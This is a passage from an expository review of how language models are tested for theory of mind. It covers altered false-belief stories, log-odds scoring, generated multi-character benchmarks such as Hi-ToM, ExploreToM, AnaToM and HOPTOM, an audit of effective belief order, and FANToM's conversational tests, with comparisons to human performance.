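With a transparent bag, the model still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as Sam's belief. But when the prompt was about which snack Sam loves eating, it favoured popcorn at 58%. Ullman first reported an error on that prompt too, and later found that an accidental double space had made "chocolate" the likelier answer. A model following a stable rule about what Sam can see would not change its answer because of a double space.

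Some of the altered stories are unclear, however. Ullman kept the original's closing remark that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. In the phone-call version, this seems to conflict with Mark having told him the plan. In the version about Mark, neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might make a reader suspect that somebody has moved the cat again. The transparent version is less affected by this problem, because John can see where the cat is whatever happened earlier.

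### What a failure on an altered story shows

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine correctly answered a hundred easy multiplications, such as 3 × 7, but failed completely on 213 × 261, we would not say it had 99% success at multiplication, because someone who knew how to multiply could do both. On this view, a few well-chosen failures show that a model has not learned the general method.

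Kosinski replied that eight altered stories based on two tasks cannot reveal how often a model fails. He also pointed out that failures, like successes, can have causes unrelated to the ability being tested. Children from poor families once failed an intelligence test item because they did not know the word "regatta", and a model might fail the transparent-container story because it does not understand transparency.

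Later work largely answered the first reply. Shapira and colleagues applied the transparent alteration to a whole set of unexpected-contents stories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, confirmed this result and then tested the second reply.

In one story by Pi and his co-workers, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to complete the sentence "She loves eating". Since she can see the ice cream, the answer should be ice cream. The researchers collected twenty responses to each of fourteen such stories, then spelled out, one at a time, the inferences a reader has to make.

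| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
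| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Guessing between the two foods would be right half the time, so a score of 20% means the models were systematically choosing the label. Explaining that anyone could see inside made no difference. This counts against Kosinski's suggestion that the word "transparent" was the problem, though Pi and colleagues concede that it does not rule the suggestion out. GPT-4 improved most when the story mentioned that Anna recognised the contents. The added length cannot explain this, because a sentence of almost the same length about recognising the label helped far less.

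Pi and his co-workers concluded that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, interpret the result more favourably to the models, attributing many of the errors to a limited grasp of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag.

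That interpretation is too generous. If the difficulty were mainly physical, telling GPT-4 that anyone can see inside should have helped. GPT-4 failed to infer what Anna knows from what she is looking at. Working out who has access to what information is most of what a false-belief story requires, and a writer who adds that Anna recognises the contents has done that part for the model. Given this information, GPT-4 could usually draw the right conclusion.

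### How people do on the same tests

Ullman assumed that people would find his alterations trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested this assumption as part of a larger comparison of people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open model LLaMA2-70B. They gave 757 people one altered false-belief story each, and people also failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models did poorly too, and Hu and colleagues note that models did significantly worse than people. So failing an altered story cannot by itself show that someone lacks theory of mind, but if a model does much worse than people on the same story, the difference still needs an explanation.

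The main part of the study tested false beliefs, irony, hints, misleading or non-literal remarks, and faux pas, in which someone gives offence without realising it. Every model and nearly every person passed the standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 matched or beat people on everything except faux pas. In one faux pas story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew that Jill had just bought them. GPT-4 tended to reply that there was not enough information to tell, but when asked which was more likely, it always answered correctly that the speaker had not known. LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the original question, for which the right answer was always that the speaker did not know. But when the researchers wrote versions implying that the speaker did know, it answered no differently than when the story gave no hint either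 way.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspect that developers trained newer models specifically to solve these tasks, because scores rose so suddenly. A model trained this way should attribute false beliefs to characters in any story that resembles the familiar ones, so they suggest treating a wrong answer about a transparent container as a sign of such training. However, people also make mistakes on altered stories without this training, and GPT-4's errors mostly disappeared when Anna recognised the contents. Their call for stories with a radically different structure, and not just new names and objects, is a better suggestion.

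The wording of an altered story can also mislead. Hu and colleagues give the example of a hard drive that contains audio files but is labelled "video files". A boss tells a newly hired engineer to ignore the label, so she should believe that the drive contains audio. But the story introduces the label with "yet, confusingly", which a reader may take as a hint that somebody will be confused. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the extra demands a test makes, include controls for them, and measure how people do on the same items.

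### Matching people's answers and matching their computation

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two different meanings of "having" theory of mind. A model could give the same answers as people about what others believe or want, or it could also reach those answers by the same computation. Studies reporting success mostly support the first claim, whereas Ullman and others who altered the stories were trying to refute the second, so both sides could be right about the same model.

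The paper illustrates the difference with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal touches the dot after looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognised itself, or that the test was useless for animals.

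Ullman used similar reasoning to reject Kosinski's dilemma that either models that pass the tests have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people. Ullman argued that when we judge someone's mind, we consider how their behaviour is produced as well as the behaviour itself. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but not to ignore a recording of the same words. Similarly, a false-belief test could be valid for children, who learn from far less language than a model does, but not for models.

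This argument makes it hard to say what evidence would be enough to show that a model has theory of mind. Ullman allows that a future model might pass all his alterations and still lack it. He also chose not to publish a systematic way of generating more alterations, because developers could train models on them. If no set of answers can settle the question, researchers will need evidence from inside the model, such as its activations and parameters.

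Hu and her co-authors would like tests to focus on computation, but psychologists disagree about which computation people use. Some think we have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and reason backwards from what we see someone do. Others think we simulate the person with our own decision-making, and still others think we associate visible features directly with mental states. Until this is settled, nobody can show that a model's method matches ours. An experiment can still show that a model uses a particular shortcut, and the first sense of theory of mind may be enough for a user who only needs correct answers.

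### Comparing the probabilities of the two locations

Two studies from 2026 take a different approach to scoring. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can compare the probabilities of the two locations without asking for an answer. Sean Trott and colleagues wrote the stories in 2023 for a study of a single GPT-3 model. In one of them, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers calculate

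log-odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 6% and "fridge" 2%, the log-odds are log 3, which is positive, so the model favours the garage, where the wine started. That is correct only if David missed the move. The other 92% may belong to other words. The method therefore detects preferences too weak to appear in the model's reply, but it can also score an answer as correct when the model would rarely produce it.

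Each of the twelve basic stories has sixteen versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions combine four choices: whether David sees the move, whether the last sentence is about what he thinks or where he goes to get the wine, which location is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last. Each location appears exactly twice. A model that always answered with the location mentioned first, or always with the one mentioned last, would therefore score 50%. When David sees the move, he goes out afterwards and comes back, so a model that treated his belief as false just because he cannot see the wine would fail.

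Both 2026 studies used open models, whose probabilities and size anyone can check. They leave out the closed frontier models, which now routinely pass the standard false-belief story. GPT-4 was already at ceiling on it in 2023. The scores below are useful for studying what smaller models learn from text, but they do not indicate the limits of current AI. The failures on Ullman's alterations do not indicate them either, because they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

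*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models from five families. For 14 (34%), the log-odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. This is a weaker requirement than answering correctly. A model could favour the garage in every passage, and so get every true-belief passage wrong, but still count as sensitive if it favoured the garage less when David had seen the move.

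The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people in the 2023 study. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. People scored almost perfectly on the false-belief stories used by Strachan and colleagues, so scores from the two sets of stories are not directly comparable.

Trott and colleagues also tested whether the statistics of language could explain how people answer. They predicted each person's answer from a model's log-odds, the wording of the last sentence and the order of the locations, then added whether the character had seen the move. This addition would not help if the model's probabilities already captured everything that influenced people, but it improved the prediction substantially for all 41 models. The effect of seeing the move was also larger in people than in any of the models.

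People and models were both more likely to choose the starting location when the sentence used the verb "thinks", as in "David thinks the wine is in the", than when it was about where he would look. This may be because we often use "thinks" when we doubt that somebody is right. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models, so exposure to language alone could explain the human effect.

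The word statistics these models learn therefore account for some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to what a character knows. A larger model might extract more from text, so this result does not prove that text lacks the necessary information. Even if a model matched people perfectly, that would only show that a system can learn this behaviour from text, and people might still have learned it another way.

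### When the ability appears in training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same passages to saved copies of models from different stages of training. They compared the OLMo 2 family, trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with the Pythia family, trained on about 300 billion. Pythia models of every size and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed near chance. The two larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, rose above chance late in training. A model apparently needs both enough capacity and enough training text to perform above chance on these passages.

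The wording of the last sentence strongly influenced the results. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the starting location, calculated from its average accuracy over the main stage of training.

| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move (starting location correct) | 68% | 30% |
| David saw the move (starting location wrong) | 50% | 22% |

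Changing what David knows shifts the choice by 18 percentage points in the first column and 8 in the second. Changing the wording shifts it by 38 points in the first row and 28 in the second, although the wording should make no difference. These averages include early copies that had learned little. Late in the main stage, the model abruptly got better on false-belief passages without "thinks" and, at the same time, worse on true-belief passages with it. A general shift towards the starting location would cause both changes, so the improvement may not come from better tracking of David's knowledge. Further training on instructions and human preferences raised accuracy on the false-belief passages without "thinks", but the verb still influenced the model's choice.

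Rivière and colleagues then asked about Marta, much as Ullman had asked about Mark. She moved the wine herself, so the correct answer is always the fridge. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model gave the garage a higher probability. That probability was also higher when David had missed the move, although his ignorance doesn't affect what Marta knows.

The researchers also tested state tracking, keeping a correct record of where objects and characters are as events happen. They asked where the object was at the start and end of the story, who had put it in its original place, and who had moved it. The model learned to answer the location questions earlier and more accurately than the belief questions. It could also identify who had moved the object, but when asked who had originally put it in place, it tended to name the mover again. So the model could answer that Marta had moved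 the wine to the fridge and still predict that she would think it was in the garage.

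## Generated stories with many characters, and whether they need nested reasoning

A program can generate thousands of unexpected-transfer stories, each with an answer key, by choosing characters, rooms and containers, arranging a sequence of moves and exits, and recording what each character believes after every step. Researchers have used these programs to make the task harder, usually by adding characters and asking about more deeply nested beliefs. But a question that names four characters may depend on a single event that all four saw. An audit from October 2026 found that most of the deeply nested questions in three well-known collections need fewer separate pieces of evidence than their wording suggests.

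### From two characters to five

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) introduced ToMi in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. Its stories stay close to the Sally-Anne test. A program picks two main characters, a room, an object and two containers. Both characters enter the room, and the story gives the object's location. The program then shuffles one move of the object with one or two changes of room, so that a model cannot rely on a fixed order of events. It may also add a third character who enters and leaves, and irrelevant sentences about who likes what. Finally, it discards surplus stories to leave equal numbers with true beliefs, first-order false beliefs and second-order false beliefs.

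Generated answer keys can still be wrong. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that ToMi leaves the location of some containers ambiguous and mislabels some second-order questions.

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, extended the format to five characters, up to three chapters and fourth-order beliefs. After leaving the room, characters may also make false claims about the object, in public or in private. Whether a listener believes a claim depends on who left the room later, as in the prompt Wu and colleagues went on to use. Here is one of the stories, slightly condensed:

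1. William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah enter the hall, where the carrot is in the red basket.
2. William leaves, then Jack, then Charlotte.
3. Noah moves the carrot to the green envelope and leaves.
4. Hannah moves it back to the red basket and leaves.
5. All five enter the waiting room, where Charlotte publicly claims that the carrot is in the green envelope.
6. Hannah privately tells Charlotte that it is in the blue container.

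The model has to choose from fifteen containers in answer to "Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?"

GPT-4 averaged about 59% on Hi-ToM in June 2023. It often seemed to stop before working through every level of nested belief. 60% of its fourth-order answers repeated its answer to the first-order question about the same story, although the correct answers to the two questions matched only 22% of the time. Four models from 2026 averaged 73% when told to reason step by step. These scores are approximate because Hi-ToM contains each question twice, and for 138 of its 600 questions the two copies have different official answers.

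### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) allowed many more kinds of events. In its system, ExploreToM, a character can salt an apple, pass on news, watch something in secret, or miss an event in the same room while looking at a phone. The designers program how each action changes the world, each character's beliefs, and each character's beliefs about the others' beliefs.

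ExploreToM then searches for stories that a chosen model finds difficult. It builds a story three actions at a time, asks the model questions about each partial story, and gives priority to those with the lowest

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the model's accuracy on the partial story s, and h(s) is lower when random continuations of s are more likely to meet the designer's requirements, such as a certain number of characters. On the hardest combinations of actions, GPT-4o scored 9% and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. Because the program searched for failures, these figures don't indicate how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

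Sclar and her co-workers had good reason not to rely on random stories, since in most of them everybody ends up believing the same thing. They call a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which character it is about. When they generated random stories from ToMi's basic actions, only 13% of those with two characters and two moves had at least one interesting question. With four characters and four moves, the share was still 32%.

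The search did not solve this problem, because about half the questions it produced were uninteresting, and the models did worse on those. GPT-4o answered 58% of the interesting questions correctly and 37% of the uninteresting ones. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to poor state tracking, since when every character would give the same answer, a model only has to track events correctly. But many uninteresting questions ask what a character thinks, so a model could track the object correctly and still answer as if the character were mistaken. Asking separate questions about facts and beliefs would help distinguish these explanations.

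### Changing one feature at a time

Suzuki, Ishigaki and Maeda (2025) used a program to generate the 7,000 stories in *AnaToM*. Each story has two moves of an object and two changes of room. The basic version has three characters, three objects and three containers, and other versions raise one of these numbers to four or five. Every story comes with six separate questions: one about the past (memory), one about the present (reality), and four about beliefs, covering a true and a false belief at both the first and second order.

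| Accuracy | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 70.8% | 92.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Reality | 97.1% | 88.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| First-order true belief | 45.1% | 52.0% | 57.4% | 82.9% |
| First-order false belief | 40.4% | 27.5% | 29.7% | 74.1% |
| Second-order true belief | 27.2% | 35.6% | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Second-order false belief | 35.9% | 55.4% | 3.7% | 54.6% |

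GPT-4o-mini almost always answered correctly when asked where the object was, but it was wrong about 43% of the time when asked where a character who also knew the location thought it was. So a model can fail a question on which belief and reality agree without having lost track of the facts, contrary to what Sclar and colleagues assumed. However, some of the errors may occur because the answer key assumes that characters start out knowing where everything in their room is, and the prompt does not include this rule.

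Llama-3-70B did twice as well on second-order false beliefs as on first-order ones. This would be strange if it worked out what one character thinks before working out what another thinks about that, and suggests it used some other rule.

Adding characters generally lowered accuracy more than adding objects or containers. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on first-order false beliefs fell from 77.0% to 63.8% when the number of characters rose from three to five, but barely changed with two extra objects or containers. On second-order false beliefs, its accuracy fell almost as much with two extra objects (from 57.6% to 52.3%) as with two extra characters (to 51.3%).

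By contrast, ExploreToM stories with more characters tended to be equally hard or easier. Sclar and colleagues suggest that when the number of important actions is fixed, extra characters do little, and easy questions about them raise average accuracy. AnaToM limits this effect by asking the same six types of question about every story.

The order of events also mattered, but no order was hardest for every model. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.0% on first-order false beliefs when both room changes came before both moves, and 60.5% when the two kinds of event alternated, starting with a move. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, did better on the alternating stories. All four models are now old and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so AnaToM is more useful as a method than as a measure of current ability.

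### Effective order

AnaToM's comparisons take the order of a question from its wording. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should also check how many different events a reader needs to settle the nested beliefs. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (Huang, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) had earlier measured a problem's complexity by the number of states needed to solve it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* looks specifically at whether each added name brings in a new event.

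Suppose a question names k characters, q₁ to qₖ, starting with the outermost. Its prefixes are the shorter questions made from the first name, the first two names, and so on. For each prefix of j names, let sⱼ be the latest event that settles the answer. For "Charlotte thinks", that is the last event that set Charlotte's own belief about the carrot. For "Charlotte thinks Jack thinks", it is the last relevant event that Charlotte knows about and takes Jack to know about too. The effective order is the number of different events in the list:

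r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

A question has full effective order if r = k, so that every name brings in a different event.

Without the two claims at the end of the story, the carrot question has an effective order of 1. Charlotte last learned about the carrot's location at the beginning, when all five characters were in the hall. She knows that Jack, Hannah and William were there and that each of them knew the others were there, so the same event settles all four prefixes. A reader who drops the last three names and works out only what Charlotte thinks will get the right answer, the red basket. So will a reader who only works out where the carrot actually is, because Hannah put it back.

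The same question can have an effective order of 4 in a different story. Everyone again sees the carrot in the red basket. William leaves, and Noah moves it to the envelope while the others watch. Hannah leaves, and Noah moves it to a drawer. Jack leaves, and Noah moves it to a crate while Charlotte watches.

| Belief | Original story without the claims | Altered story |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotte thinks | basket (start) | crate (third move) |
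| Charlotte thinks Jack thinks | basket (start) | drawer (second move) |
| Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks | basket (start) | envelope (first move) |
| Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks | basket (start) | basket (start) |

Restoring the claims to the original story raises its effective order to at least 2. Charlotte believes Hannah's private message because Hannah left the hall after her, but Charlotte expects Jack to believe her own public claim.

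Low effective order is common even in simple stories. Of the six second-order beliefs in the kitchen story traced earlier, only Mary's and Alice's beliefs about what John thinks have full effective order. Mary's move determines where the two women believe the chocolate is, but they know that John last saw it in the drawer. For each of the other four beliefs, a single event determines both layers.

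### The audit of ToMi, ExploreToM and Hi-ToM

You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in the three collections.

| | Order of belief | Questions | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Hi-ToM looks worse than ToMi in the last column, but its questions have four layers to separate instead of two. At second order, 40.0% of Hi-ToM's questions have full effective order, slightly more than in ToMi. The share falls to 9.2% at third order and 2.5%, or three questions, at fourth. All three come from stories in which characters make claims. For 89 of the 120 fourth-order questions, one or two events determine the answer.

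Three patterns account for the layers that add no new event. You and colleagues give their shares for Hi-ToM:

- Subsumed perspectives (54%): the added character shares the event that already settled an outer layer. In the carrot story, Hannah was in the hall for everything Charlotte and Jack saw, so adding her name changes nothing.
- Idle gaps (33%): the characters saw different parts of the story, but nothing happened to the object in between. William, Jack and Charlotte leave one after another while the carrot stays in the basket.
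- Reported mental states (13%): a single claim or explicit statement settles several layers at once.

Idle gaps were the main reason questions in the other two collections fell short of full effective order. They affected 766 of the 1,275 such questions in ToMi and 2,881 of the 3,080 in ExploreToM.

You et al. also checked for answer coincidence, where the correct answer matches the object's real location or the answer to a shorter prefix of the question. This is a separate problem, because different events can put the object in the same place. It affected 66.7% of Hi-ToM's second-order questions and 85.0% of its fourth-order ones. He et al. reported a much lower figure of 22%, but they compared the full question with the first-order question about the innermost character (William in the carrot story), whereas You et al. shortened the question from the other end and counted a match with any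 prefix or with reality. A model using a single shortcut would not necessarily score 85%, since it would have to choose the right simplification for each question.

The audit has limits. For ExploreToM, it covers only questions about location, which make up 36% of the second-order questions in the released sample. On ToMi questions labelled as not needing theory of mind, the program that calculated the answers matched only 68% of the official ones. You et al. attribute this to inconsistent labels, which others had already reported.

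Questions with a low effective order can still be hard. ExploreToM has the lowest average effective order of the three, yet GPT-4o's 9% score came from it. Such questions can also be useful, because cases in which the characters agree can serve as true-belief controls. The audit shows that a high score on nominally fourth-order questions is weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning.

### HOPTOM

To build their own test, HOPTOM, You and colleagues decided which event should settle each layer before writing any text. The ten plots involve secret observation, lies, honest mistakes, late arrivals and news that somebody already knew something. Each plot has ten versions with different names, settings and objects, and each version appears as both a narrative and a dialogue, giving 200 texts. Every text comes with five questions certified to have full effective order, one at each order from first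 to fifth, and four controls that have a lower effective order or share their answer with a simpler question.

The researchers tested four models in September 2026 with direct prompts that did not ask for extended reasoning. The models had to name the answer instead of choosing it from a list. The scores are for the certified questions.

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
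| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

Models that routinely pass the Sally-Anne story averaged only 20.0% on fourth-order questions. But they also missed more than a quarter of the first-order questions, which involve no nesting, so the plots themselves must be hard to follow. The 200 questions at each order are variations on only ten plots, so one unusually hard plot can lower an average by up to ten points.

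The scores also depend heavily on how the models answer. With extended thinking, the average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth, so the low scores reflect quick answers rather than the limit of what these models can do. Offering seven options raised Claude Opus 5.5 from 35.2% to 89.2% on the certified questions about the narratives. You et al. point out that options can provide cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, but that alone does not explain why GPT-6 Sol stayed at about 55% with the same options. At least for Claude Opus 5.5, the score without options is a poor measure of what the model can work out.

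### Why accuracy can rise at fifth order

GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. You and colleagues suggest that this results from how they built the questions. Each added name takes the reader back to an earlier event, as in the altered carrot story, where the answers run from the crate back to the basket. The answer to a fifth-order question is therefore one of the object's earliest locations, and a model that simply names an early location may be right. Chance could also explain the difference, which for GPT-6 Sol is seven answers out of 200.

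Full effective order does not rule out this kind of shortcut. In the altered carrot story, a reader could ignore Charlotte, Jack and Hannah, work out only what William thinks, and correctly answer "basket". You and colleagues tested two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on certified questions of second order and above. The models scored 64% and 56% when a simpler question or the object's real location gave the right answer, and both scored 10% when neither did. Scores on questions without such shortcuts are therefore better evidence of nested reasoning.

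### People find these questions hard too

Psychologists had already found a similar problem in tests for adults. Earlier studies had used true-or-false statements about short stories to conclude that most adults can follow four or five nested mental states. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, examined a nine-level statement about a man who forgets a shopping list. The correct answer was "false", but 14 of the 16 ways of cutting the chain short also led to "false", so a reader who followed only part of it would usually still answer correctly.

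Wilson and his co-workers wrote new stories in which the characters' views differed more often, so that partial reasoning would lead to errors. Adults got 80% of the five-level questions right on the original tasks and 17% on the revised ones. In a second study, adults scored 15% under ordinary conditions. Another group scored 45% after the researchers offered large bonuses, encouraged them to take as long as they needed, and helped them with a strategy.

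The difficulty is less surprising if we count the possibilities. With A people, L locations and up to R levels of nesting, Wilson and colleagues calculate that there are

AL × (AL − L)ᴿ⁻¹

possible mental states to consider. Two people and two locations give 4 possibilities at the first level and 64 at the fifth.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 matched adults on true-or-false statements with a published order of two to six. You and colleagues estimate that no statement above the third of those orders has full effective order. For about half of the more deeply nested true statements, the story states the nested belief outright. Matching adults on this test therefore reveals little about deeply nested reasoning in models or people.

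You et al. gave part of HOPTOM to 20 adults from a Chinese online survey panel. Each person read three stories and answered all nine questions about each without being able to reread it. They scored 58.3% on the certified questions at first order, 31.7% at second, 58.3% at third, 6.7% at fourth and 11.7% at fifth, or about 9% for the two highest orders combined. They scored 41.7% on the fourth-order controls, so having a simpler way to reach the answer seems to have helped.

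This small pilot doesn't show that the models outperform people. The models had the full text while they answered, whereas the participants had to rely on memory. Each order had only three certified questions, so a single confusing one could change the score a lot, which may be why people did better at third order than at second. We don't know how well the participants would have done with the text in front of them and the help Wilson's participants received.

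The low human scores make it misleading to treat failure at fourth or fifth order as a lack of theory of mind. Adults understand each other's beliefs every day and still fail these questions. The task's other demands may be to blame, as Bloom and German argued about three-year-olds. Here, people must remember a complicated series of events and work through a long chain of names. Their scores rose from 15% to 45% when they were given time, money and a strategy, which supports this interpretation. A model may still need to track such chains when several people share information selectively, and HOPTOM can test whether it does. HOPTRACE, a method You and colleagues propose alongside the test, has the model record the events first and then uses an ordinary program to work through the chain of names.

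## Conversations in which people come and go and beliefs change

In the stories so far, a narrator reports where an object is and who leaves the room. In a conversation, people learn things from each other, and anyone who steps out misses what the others say. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a test built on this. In its opening example, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, and the question is what breed she thinks the dog is.

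Kailey's coffee break corresponds to Sally's walk, and the news about the breed corresponds to Anne moving the marble. Like the child who watches Anne, a model given the whole conversation has information that Kailey lacks.

The parallel is not exact, because Sally comes back with a false belief, while Kailey never heard anything about the breed. The correct answer is therefore that Kailey doesn't know. A reader can work this out from a list of who was present, without considering whether an earlier belief persists. Another item comes closer to testing a false belief. Anna tells Sabrina that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina then returns and hears Anna mention that upbeat songs motivate her. According to the answer key, Gina thinks that Anna motivated herself with music.

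### FANToM's questions and its all-or-nothing score

FANToM has 256 conversations, all small talk written by a language model. Each starts with two or three people, and up to five can take part at a time. For each piece of information that somebody missed, Kim and colleagues ask six types of question.

| Type | Form | Correct answer about Linda's dog |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Say what breed Kailey would think the dog is | She does not know |
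| Belief | Choose between two statements of what Kailey believes | She does not know |
| Answerability | List everyone who could correctly name the breed | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability | Say yes or no for each person | No for Kailey, yes for the others |
| Information access | After being told the breed, list everyone who knows it | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access | Say yes or no for each person | No for Kailey, yes for the others |

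All six questions depend on who was there when Linda described the dog. The answerability questions add a step, because the model isn't told the breed and has to find it.

Suppose a model replies that Kailey does not know the breed, but then lists her among the people who do. The first answer is correct, so the model would get full marks on a test with only the belief question, even though its second answer is wrong and contradicts the first. Kim and colleagues call this "illusory" theory of mind. To detect it, they count a set of questions as passed only if every answer in it is correct. Their strictest score, ALL*, covers all six question types, while ALL leaves out the free reply about belief. Because the yes-or-no questions ask about each person in the conversation, a typical set requires about twelve correct answers even for ALL.

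The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right belief 73.3% of the time, but it got only 37.8% of the answerability lists right and passed only 12.3% of sets on ALL. The list score is lower partly because one wrong judgment makes the whole list wrong. A model that judged each of four people correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 55% of lists right. GPT-4 scored 85.9 on the yes-or-no version, but its list score was well below 55%, so the form of the question also made a difference.

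The list questions also work as a kind of true-belief control, because a correct list has to include everyone who knows the information. Most errors came from including people who had missed it. When Kim and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the models included fewer of these people, but most models also left out more people who did know. Some of the apparent improvement was therefore a general shift towards answering that people don't know. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar imbalance on a reworded version of ToMi, where OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones.

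### People, GPT-4 and the 2026 rerun

Eleven computer science students answered 32 sets of FANToM questions between them and passed 28, or 87.5%. This is a score on ALL rather than the stricter ALL*, because the students were not asked the free-reply question. They were not asked the yes-or-no questions either, since their lists already contained those answers, so a student could pass a set with far fewer replies than a model needed. GPT-4 scored 12.3% on ALL and 8.2% on ALL*.

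In 2026, Lukas Frei reran part of the test on newer models and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. He used 174 of the 870 sets, chosen to keep the original mix of question types and lengths. The original program marked replies by matching words and measuring text similarity, which can misjudge free-form replies, so he used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, instead. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4% of sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each passed more than 60%.

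| | Tested by | Sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Kim and colleagues | 87.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Kim and colleagues | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023, thinking step by step | Kim and colleagues | 26.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on other FANToM conversations | Kim and colleagues | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o, thinking step by step | *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* | 40.7% |
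| DeepSeek R1 | *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Frei | 67.4% |

The rise from 12.3% to 67.4% is large but somewhat overstates the improvement. GPT-4 already reached 26.6% when it reasoned step by step, and the change of grader may have affected the scores. A high score can also come from training on this type of conversation. Flan-T5-XL, a much weaker model from Google, passed 0.1% of sets before such training and 53.7% afterwards, on topics it had not seen.

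The gap between GPT-5.5 and people is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With only 32 human sets, a 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from roughly 7 to 33 points. The comparison also favours people because they had fewer answers to get right, and it favours them even more if Frei's score includes the free replies, as his description suggests.

On the belief questions alone, models' scores are much closer to people's. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 324 of these questions, and it got 88.0% right when told to reason step by step. The students got 93.8% of the multiple-choice belief questions right. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) compared published results on four tests and found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem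 before answering, had their clearest advantage on FANToM. They suggest that the all-or-nothing rule magnifies other models' inconsistency, and that reasoning models find the right solution more reliably rather than having acquired a new way of thinking about minds.

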